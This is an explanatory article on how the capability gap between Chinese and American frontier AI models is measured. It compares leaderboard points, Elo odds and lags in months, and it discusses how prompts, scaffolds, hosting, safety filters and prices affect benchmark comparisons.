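# Measuring the capability gap between Chinese and American frontier AI models

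## Who is compared, and why the published figures disagree

American and Chinese companies compete to build the strongest language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The capability gap is the difference in capability, on a given date, between the best model that American companies have released and the best that Chinese companies have released. Most estimates put the American models ahead, but they disagree on the size of the gap and measure it in different units.

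The table below gives five estimates from 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is a yearly survey of the field. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each ran their own tests, and AISI's results appear in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, made the October comparison, which Mint reported. The last row uses the Intelligence Index, a single score that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the index's standings in late November.

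| Published by | Date (2026) | Chinese models behind by | What the figure compares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI | April | 2.7% | The top model of each country, rated by people's votes on pairs of answers |
| CAISI | May | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier American models, in five technical fields |
| AISI | July | 4 to 7 months | Open-weight and closed models, on hacking tasks only |
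| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October | about 3% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an Anthropic model, on the benchmark LiveBench |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | late November | 18 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, on the Intelligence Index |

These figures measure different things, so none of them refutes another. A figure can also change without any change in the models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page lists a score of 55 for the model in October and 47 after a revision of the index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on 4 December, but that gap may well come from the older version of the index.

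### Models, agents and tests

A language model is a very large mathematical function that predicts text. Its developer starts with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and tunes them on an enormous body of writing until the model is good at guessing what comes next. In a second stage the developer sets the model tasks and rewards good results. This is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave like assistants, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains. (Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude.)

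A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. It can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, and the user pays for the extra text. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew the world's attention to such models in January 2025 with its R1. Developers now usually let the user choose how long a model works on a problem, so a score means little unless the setting is reported with it. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at its maximum setting.

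An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software called a scaffold lets the model run commands or open files, returns the results and prompts it for the next step, sometimes hundreds of times. In one of AISI's tests, an agent has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

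A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the rule depends on the kind of task. Some tasks are checkable, meaning that a program can mark the answer right or wrong. It compares a maths answer with the correct number, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests. Other tasks are open-ended. A market analysis or a letter to an angry client can be good in many ways, and somebody has to judge it. (Open-ended tasks have no connection with open-weight models, in spite of the names.)

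The table mixes the two kinds. Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where visitors send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. CAISI's eight-month figure is based mostly on tasks with a right answer.

### The companies and their current models

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*), and Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index at the end of that month. OpenAI's strongest public models are its GPT-6 Astra series. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of which was Gemini 4 Neon (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*,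 2026). Meta, with Muse Wonder, and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models.

The Chinese side is more crowded. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery firm. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, is the best placed as of early December. DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, released V4 Pro in April and V4.1 Flash in September. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a Tsinghua University spin-off that released GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. Tencent (Hy4), Xiaomi (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also have their own model families.

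Estimates often use different Chinese companies for the comparison because there are so many contenders. CAISI and Bloomberg Intelligence each used a DeepSeek model, while the late-November index standings put Kimi first. The order also changes quickly. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index when it appeared. A month later, Tom's Hardware found OpenAI, Google and Meta all ahead of it on the revised index.

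### Open against closed is a different comparison

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests. The largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 5.6 terabytes, as IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* points out. But a company with its own servers can run such a model without sending any data to China, and can modify the model as it likes.

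Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models and the leading American ones don't, so comparisons of open and closed models are often treated as comparisons of China and America. AISI set out to measure the gap between open and closed models for safety reasons, because once weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. The two open models it reported on, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, happened to be Chinese. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented the result as China gaining on America. It left out that every task was a hacking task, although AISI had warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

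Using the best open-weight model in place of the best Chinese model changes the measured gap more in some months than in others. Stanford HAI gives both comparisons from the Arena ratings of March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, scored 1,503. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, was 49 points lower, while the best Chinese model, ByteDance's closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was only 39 points lower. Treating the open-weight gap as the Chinese gap would have overstated the Chinese gap by about a quarter.

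The same mistake has become easier to make. Alibaba's earlier flagships were open, but *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company sells Qwen4-Max only as a service, so a survey of open-weight models now misses Alibaba's largest model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also closed for its first days, until Moonshot posted the weights in early November.

Some American open-weight models trail closed models by more than the Chinese ones do. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared the release date of each major open-weight model with that of an earlier closed model that scored at least as high. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a summary in Japanese, gives delays of 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 71 for Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Among small models the two countries are level, at least on one index. Tom's Hardware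 lists Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, at 20 points, the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was both the top open-weight model and the top Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, so the open-versus-closed and Chinese-versus-American comparisons agreed there.

### A common explanation, and its doubters

Many people attribute the mixed results to the kind of task. They say Chinese models come close to American ones on tasks where a program can check the answer, especially maths and coding, and fall further behind on tasks that require open-ended judgement.

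This hypothesis combines claims from two sources. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* (August 2025), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared AI with students who cram for entrance exams. High marks may then reflect practice at the test more than general ability. Allen was speaking of AI in general, though the article was about China's gains. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese models could get such practice. Chinese companies can collect code written by American models, test whether it works, and train their own models on the result. The article argues that China has borrowed most, and comes closest to the US, in coding by agents.

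CAISI's results only partly fit the hypothesis. As it predicts, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of the best American model on all three maths benchmarks. But it did far worse on hacking challenges and on translating software between programming languages, even though a program can mark those tasks too. These results suggest that checkability alone does not explain the size of the gap.

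Other results conflict with the hypothesis. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Tencent's Hy4 came first in a blind test judged by 213 finance professionals. In Moonshot's own score table, which IT之家 reprinted, Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks (1,846 against 1,866), but falls well short on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions (39.4% against 60.9%). The hypothesis predicts the opposite pattern, though a developer's own table deserves some suspicion. NDTV reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called the earlier Kimi K3 a genuinely capable model.

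### Who uses the number

Buyers want to know how much ability they give up for a lower price; CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Governments are interested in the gap for security reasons. AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before today's best hacking abilities appear in models without safeguards, and the White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, as NIST, CAISI's parent agency, noted in 2025. By December 2026 the size of the gap had also become central to an argument about slowing AI down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on the condition that democracies slow by no more than their lead over China. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed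 limits, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead and a sixth of an eight-month one, so it matters which estimate is right. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", which 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes as the case against slowing. ChinaTalk counters that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because it estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, doubts that any figure will settle the matter, since nobody in Washington had a clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough.

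## What a gap means: points, odds and months

Two of the five estimates in the opening table put the Chinese models about 3% behind. Neither percentage measures how much more capable the American model is, so 3% doesn't necessarily mean the models are nearly tied.

### Percentages and points

Stanford HAI's 2.7% comes from dividing the top American model's Arena rating, 1,503, by the top Chinese model's, 1,464, which is 39 points lower. But the zero of the scale is arbitrary, because the votes determine only the differences between ratings, and whoever runs the list picks a convenient starting number. With the same votes, the gap would shrink to 1.6% if Arena added 1,000 to every rating, and grow to 8.4% if it subtracted 1,000.

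The difference itself does mean something. Under the Elo formula, which chess federations use, a player rated d points above an opponent should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 39 this gives 0.556. Leaving ties aside, voters comparing the two models' answers would prefer the American model's about 55.6% of the time, which is odds of 5 to 4. The formula doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were.

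Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% has a different problem. LiveBench scores are shares of the available marks, so they have a true zero and can be compared in percentages, but the percentage depends on whether we compare marks earned or marks lost. The Anthropic model scored 83.4, about 3% more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 81.1. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 marks, about 14% more than the Anthropic model's 16.6. Both percentages are correct. For a company that has to find and fix a model's mistakes, the 14% is probably closer to the difference in cost.

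The same gap in points means a larger relative difference in errors as scores rise. A model 2.3 points behind the leader makes about 5% more errors than the leader if the leader scores 50, and more than twice as many if the leader scores 98.

Points also depend on which questions are in the test. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its Intelligence Index to a new version, which dropped three benchmarks, added two and revised three others. The switch widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 3 points to 12, or from about 5% of Kimi's score to 26%. By late November the gap had reached the 18 points shown in the opening table. Most of this further increase came from the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 points, compared with 58 for the previous leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The new test version therefore accounts for nine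 of the 15 points by which the gap grew in about a month.

### Looking backward and looking forward

A gap in months avoids some of this. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* gave both kinds of figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than GLM-5.2 on an average of benchmarks, and a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out in February, about four months earlier. The four-month figure doesn't depend on where the scale starts, because it compares GLM-5.2 with an older model of about the same ability rather than with the leader at the time.

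That is a backward-looking lag, the time since the leader's frontier was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag is the forecast time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but they can differ widely if they don't.

The summer of 2025 is a good test because the outcome is now known. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted to many benchmarks. Its zero is arbitrary too. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the group set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and that only differences between models are meaningful. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the best Chinese model on the index was at a level that American models had passed in April, so the backward-looking lag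 was a little under four months. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, GLM-5.1 (149.94) almost reached GPT-5's level on 7 April 2026, and Kimi K2.6 (151.60) passed it on 20 April. Chinese models had therefore taken about eight months to catch up with GPT-5, twice as long as the backward-looking lag might have suggested.

People often give a forward-looking lag when the question is about a backward-looking one, or the reverse. The June Hindustan Times article that gave GLM-5.2 a four-month lag also reported that Elon Musk expected China to match the current frontier by early 2027, a forward-looking lag of more than half a year. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it wouldn't take that long. Neither forecast contradicts the four-month figure, because that figure looks backward.

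### Three ways to date a model

To calculate a backward-looking lag, the analyst has to choose a date when American models reached the Chinese model's score. Models appear one at a time, so the Chinese score almost always falls between two earlier American scores instead of matching one exactly.

One choice is the first American model to outscore the Chinese one. Sebastian Raschka used this method to get the delays of 71 to 175 days in the previous section. It gives the shortest lag, because the American developers may have passed the Chinese model's level some time before they released anything. The lag is also the same whether the American model scores slightly higher or far higher.

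Another reference point is the last American leader that the Chinese model has matched or beaten. This gives the longest lag. It ignores how far the Chinese model has surpassed that older leader, so a model that just misses the next American leader's score is treated the same as one that only matches the older leader.

DeepSeek's R1 was about one month behind if we count from the release of OpenAI's o1, or more than four if we count from o1-mini. On Epoch AI's scale, R1 scored 139.33 when it appeared on 20 January 2025. o1-mini had scored 136.44 in September 2024, and o1 had reached 142.28 on 17 December. Measuring R1 more precisely wouldn't settle which lag to use, because its whole confidence interval (136.87 to 141.20) lies between the two American scores. The two lags differ by three months because no American company released a model with a score between those two during that time.

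The remaining method is to draw a trend line through the American frontier and read off the date when it crossed the Chinese score. Haselhorst plots each group's running-best score against time and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the curves. Those curves rise in steps, which a fitted line smooths out, so the estimated lag no longer jumps with each release. But the fitted line can cross the Chinese score on a date when nobody could use a model that good, and it shifts whenever a new model is added to the fit. The lag also depends on the scale. Haselhorst found that lags based on ECI diverged from those in a similar chart based on the Intelligence Index.

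Government testers tend to use a looser comparison, naming the American model with the most similar results. According to NIST, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall, but similar to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the gap is six months overall and four in hacking. AISI also matched it with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long simulated attacks. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months therefore reflects the difference between two kinds of task, not a margin of error.

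### One lag worked through

Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking on 25 July 2025. In Epoch AI's table its score is 145.26. The last American leader below that score is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out on 25 March 2025 with 144.03. The first American model above it is OpenAI's o3, from 16 April, with 146.76. (OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 144.92, closer to Qwen3, but it came out on the same day as o3 and so never led.)

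No American model before Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Qwen3's score of 145.26. The best was o1, at 142.28, and every other American model above 145.26 came out after o3. Qwen3 came out 100 days after o3 and 122 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it lagged by 3.3 to 4.0 months. A straight line between the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 crosses 145.26 in early April, which gives a lag of 3.7 months. A line from o1 in December 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 gives 4.4 months.

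This is less precise than it looks, because the scores are estimates. Qwen3's confidence interval runs from 141.93 to 148.42, and moving its score to either end changes which American models it falls between. The choice of dates matters about as much. Epoch AI lists a release date for each version it scored and a separate publication date for the model. For o3, the release date is 16 April 2025 and the publication date is 20 December 2024, when OpenAI first presented the model.

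| Assumption | Lag from the American model above | Lag from the American model below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central score, release dates | 3.3 months (o3) | 4.0 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Low end of Qwen3's interval | 7.2 months (o1) | 10.4 months (o1-mini) |
| High end of Qwen3's interval | 1.5 months (o3-pro) | 3.3 months (o3) |
| Central score, publication dates | 7.1 months (o3) | 7.6 months (o1) |

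The estimated gap for one model on one scale ranges from 1.5 to 10.4 months. The extremes probably exaggerate the uncertainty, because they come from varying Qwen3's score while holding every American score fixed, and an odd benchmark can push many models' scores in the same direction. The publication dates also favor OpenAI somewhat, since the score belongs to the version of o3 that it released in April. Dating Gemini 2.5 Pro from its preview release on 9 April rather than its experimental release on 25 March cuts the gap from 4.0 months to 3.5.

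Scores can also change later, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results come in. By May 2026 Qwen3 stood at 145.81, still below o3 at 147.27, but OpenAI's o4-mini had moved from just below Qwen3 to above it. The lag stayed the same only because OpenAI had released o4-mini on the same day as o3.

### The lag since 2023

Epoch AI repeated this kind of calculation for every day from 2023 to late 2025, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the overall frontier in that period was American.

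The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, fourteen months after GPT-4's release. That model must be DeepSeek-V2, the only one from that month with a score in the table. It scored 125.54 points to GPT-4's 125.76, so it caught up only because of the one-point allowance. The minimum, four months for R1, is harder to reproduce. The written rule seems to count from the model above R1, but that would give a lag of about one month. Four months fits counting from the model below R1.

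A daily average is also higher than lags measured on release days, because the lag is at its lowest then. It drops when a strong Chinese model appears, then grows by a day every day until a better one arrives. No Chinese model in the table overtook o3 in the rest of 2025, so the lag measured from o3 rose from 3.3 months in July to eight in mid-December.

In the newest general comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed by an average of four months and 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11) between 1 January and 28 May 2026. To estimate the lag in months, it refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is generous, because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch required a strictly higher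 central score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

The seven-month and four-month figures compare different groups of models under different rules, so they don't show that China nearly halved its lag. The open-versus-closed lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by early 2026 it had grown slightly. The open-weight models near the top in early 2026 were Chinese, so four to six months is a fair but rough guide to the Chinese lag at the time.

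When reading more recent claims, it matters which subject was tested. Tom's Hardware wrote in late November that an Epoch AI report found a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The report is almost certainly Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only hacking ability. Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a separate hacking index, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. This lag doesn't measure how far GLM-5.3 is from Opus 5.5 or predict how long Z.ai will need to match it.

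Tom's Hardware also cited a Mozilla estimate from September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and forecast that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies stop others from training on their models' outputs.

### What a month of lag is worth

All these figures use models that companies have released. If American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the lag inside the laboratories is longer than the public one. The correction is simple in principle: add the American holding time to the public lag and subtract the Chinese holding time. OpenAI presented o3 almost four months before releasing it, which would lift Qwen3's lag from 3.3 months to 7.1, less however long Alibaba had kept Qwen3 to itself. Outsiders rarely know either holding time. Epoch AI notes that leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models,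 for safety or commercial reasons, and counts this among two reasons why its estimate may be too low. (The other is that open models tend to do worse on private tests.)

Some estimates deliberately exclude the strongest American models. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi wrote that one could argue for a lag of 4 to 7 months, but only by ignoring Anthropic's Mythos models, counting from public release dates and overlooking features that GLM-5.2 lacked, such as vision.

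Released models can also be withdrawn. Hindustan Times reported that on 12 June 2026, the day before Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Fable 5 still counts towards the frontier, defined as the best score that any released model has reached, but customers choosing a model that week couldn't use it, so the gap between the models available to them was smaller.

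Release delays by Chinese labs can instead make the gap look larger than it is. According to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware, Z.ai has pushed back its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If Z.ai has finished a model but not released it, the public lag overstates its distance from the frontier. Given the limited access to chips, it seems more likely that Z.ai can't finish training, in which case the longer lag is real.

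An American slowdown, such as Anthropic's six-week training delay, would show up first in the forward-looking lag, because the American level that Chinese models have to reach would stop rising. The backward-looking lag would fall only when a Chinese company released a better model.

The number of points that a month of lag represents also depends on the pace of progress. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the American frontier rose by only 1.5 points in Epoch AI's table. Between o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it rose by 11.7 points in less time. So DeepSeek-V2, with the record lag of 14 months, was only 1.7 points below the American leader when it appeared (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, already announced, widened the gap to almost seven points later that month). When Gemini 3 Pro came out, the best Chinese model was about seven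 months behind, half DeepSeek-V2's lag, but 8.7 points below, about five times DeepSeek-V2's initial gap.

Points translate roughly into the length of tasks a model can complete. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. If that still held in early 2026, the 8-point gap between open and closed models meant that the closed ones could handle tasks about three times as long, a difference that a lag of four months does not show.

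A sudden American advance can leave a backward-looking lag unchanged. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Two months later, AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from before the jump, so a larger jump would not have changed the result. It reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in its internal tests of other open-weight models.

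## Running American and Chinese models on equal terms

Estimates of the lag in months depend on scores, and scores depend on both the model and how the tester ran it. Many published comparisons mix scores from different testers. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 took some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports. The developers reran the rivals under a single setup in only eight of the 40.

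Equal terms can mean the same settings for every model, or the best settings for each. Shared settings may suit one model better than another, and choosing settings for each model lets a tester try harder with one than with another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) combines the two approaches in a way worth copying. CAISI ran its agent tests with standard software and fixed budgets, but followed Z.ai's recommendations for GLM-5.2's other settings.

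### Prompts, effort and budgets

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is one of the simplest benchmarks to run, but Epoch AI found that four popular testing programs each word the prompt differently. Their default temperatures, which control how random the model's word choices are, also range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores from repeated runs with identical settings vary about as much.

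The prompt mattered more in CAISI's maths tests. Z.ai supplies a prompt that asks GLM-5.2 for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and without it CAISI got scores 5 to 10% lower. On each of the three tests, fewer than four points separated the best and worst of the five models CAISI listed. A tester who left out the prompt would therefore have found a clear gap where CAISI found almost none. CAISI probably didn't rerun the other models with Z.ai's prompt, since the July scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those from May. Both models already scored above 95%, so the prompt could have raised their scores only slightly.

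CAISI set reasoning effort to the highest level, which DeepSeek and Anthropic call "max" and OpenAI calls "xhigh". Each developer decides how long its model works at the top setting, so these settings aren't directly comparable. The setting can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI sent requests for gpt-oss to Amazon's servers through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosts. The effort setting did not arrive correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

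Testers need to limit how much text an agent may read and write, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The scaffold usually sends the model the whole history again at each step, so a simple count would include the same text many times. CAISI counts an output token in full, an input token at 25% the first time and at 2% when it recurs. It allowed a million of these weighted tokens per task on two benchmarks and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. A model that writes at length runs out sooner, so under a tight limit its score depends on brevity as well as ability. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and it names the token limit as one likely reason, along with the system prompt and the scaffold.

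### The software around the model

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It also found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so a poor scaffold will tend to widen the gap. CAISI used ReAct, a plain scaffold. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models. To measure the most a model can do, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code, though using a scaffold tuned to each model makes the comparison less direct.

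The format of the tester's requests can favour one side. Most hosts accept an older OpenAI format, so testers can easily run many models with the same code. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its own interface raised its model's score by 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a benchmark in which a second model plays the user the agent must help. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-Bench Verified from its own newer format.

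### Precision and hosting

Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It downloaded the parameters and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. To check this setup for faults, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a maths competition.

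GPQA-Diamond alone would have been a weak check. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, compared DeepSeek's official service with six other companies that host its models. The study repeatedly sent 12 fixed prompts to each host and compared the frequency of each answer with the probabilities from the official service. All six hosts differed from the official service, but the size of the difference had little relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the host DigitalOcean passed 82.6% of the quarter of tasks that required the least from the model and 13.6% of the quarter that required the most. Wu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because long tasks are harder on any host and DigitalOcean's shortfall against the comparison service did not grow steadily with length. It still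 suggests that a host can do well on short questions and badly on agent tasks.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported reproducing only the GPQA-Diamond score. For GLM-5.2 it added AIME, which was an improvement because long answers expose faults that don't show up in short ones. Moonshot includes an earlier AIME in the tests it offers for checking hosts for the same reason. But neither GPQA-Diamond nor AIME involves tools, so they wouldn't catch a fault that affects only agents.

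Few testers can afford to run the models themselves, as CAISI does. Wu and colleagues note that Moonshot's smallest recommended setup for the older Kimi K2 takes 16 high-end chips. Most testers pay a host instead. The developer's own service is the natural reference for how a model should perform, but using it for a private test is risky because the developer could train on the questions. Epoch AI explains that developers' own services for open models often give weaker guarantees of data security than third-party hosts do, so testers may prefer a third party. With closed American models, testers must send the questions to the developer or its cloud partner. If they use a third party for the Chinese model, it runs on another company's version, while the American model runs on a setup that its developer supports.

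Suppose a Chinese model would score 80% and an American one 85%. If the Chinese model's host returns errors on 5% of requests and the tester counts these as wrong answers, the Chinese score falls to 76% and the gap grows from five points to nine. Such faults are common. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts refused requests when busy, some returned empty answers, and others cut answers off below the advertised length limit. Hosts handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so scores from a model's first weeks are the least reliable.

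For its published results, Epoch AI normally repeats failed requests until they succeed, but subtler faults may remain. It tested DeepSeek-V3.2 for its capabilities index through Fireworks, one of the hosts that had failed or empty answers in the other experiment. DeepSeek's score may still be accurate, but it measures the model as Fireworks ran it.

Moonshot reached a similar conclusion after users complained about odd scores for K2 Thinking. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong settings, such as the temperature, but also reports widespread differences between other hosts and Moonshot's own service. Moonshot has a reason to criticise those hosts because they compete with it, but the name of the host is still worth reporting. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found 23 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3/R1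 in late 2025. Hosts of the same model differed in how much text they accepted and how they handled errors, though the study did not measure accuracy.

Faulty hosting may also explain why a Chinese model does worse on private tests than on public ones, though people tend to suspect that its developer trained on the public questions. CAISI largely rules out faulty hosting in its private tests by running the models on its own servers, but it can't always do this. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 together in July, days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only selected hacking tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

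### Safety filters

Developers of closed models usually train them to refuse some requests and use separate filters to block others before or after the model processes them. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without the filters but with the trained refusals. It added no filters to the Chinese models, since anyone who runs the weights can leave them out.

Switching the filters off is the right choice for measuring ability, because a blocked request would count as a failure. But customers would get different results from the American models, because the public versions have the filters on. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in CAISI's separate test of whether models will help write software attacks. For someone with a task that the American filters block, the weaker Chinese model may be more useful. Outsiders also can't repeat the American half of the comparison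 unless the developers agree to switch the filters off for them.

### Comparing models at equal cost

A comparison of the best models ignores price, so CAISI also looked for an American model that a buyer might choose instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ruled out models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. On CAISI's overall scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That was 460 points behind the leading American model, GPT-5.5 (1,260), but 51 points ahead of GPT-5.4 mini (749), a lead barely within the margin of error.

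The two companies price tokens so differently that either model can be cheaper, depending on the task. The table applies their prices to a hypothetical agent task in which both models use the same number of tokens.

| Kind of token | Number in the example | DeepSeek V4 Pro, per million | GPT-5.4 mini, per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 200,000 | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| New input | 500,000 | $1.74 | $0.75 |
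| Repeated input, stored by the host | 9,500,000 | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Cost of the task | | $1.70 | $1.99 |

DeepSeek is 14% cheaper here because the agent keeps rereading its own history. If the task were instead to read 500,000 tokens of new documents and write a 10,000-token summary, DeepSeek would cost $0.90 and GPT-5.4 mini $0.42. Either model would use 515,000 of CAISI's weighted tokens on that task, so an equal token budget is not an equal budget in dollars. That total is slightly over the limit for SWE-Bench Verified.

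Models also differ in how much text they generate, so CAISI compared what each one cost to run. Across seven benchmarks, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which buyers also have to pay.

### Do Chinese developers exaggerate more?

For a new model, the developer's own scores are often the only ones available. *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026), a project for the AI safety fellowship programme SPAR, compared 194 pairs of scores, each from a developer and an independent tester running the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

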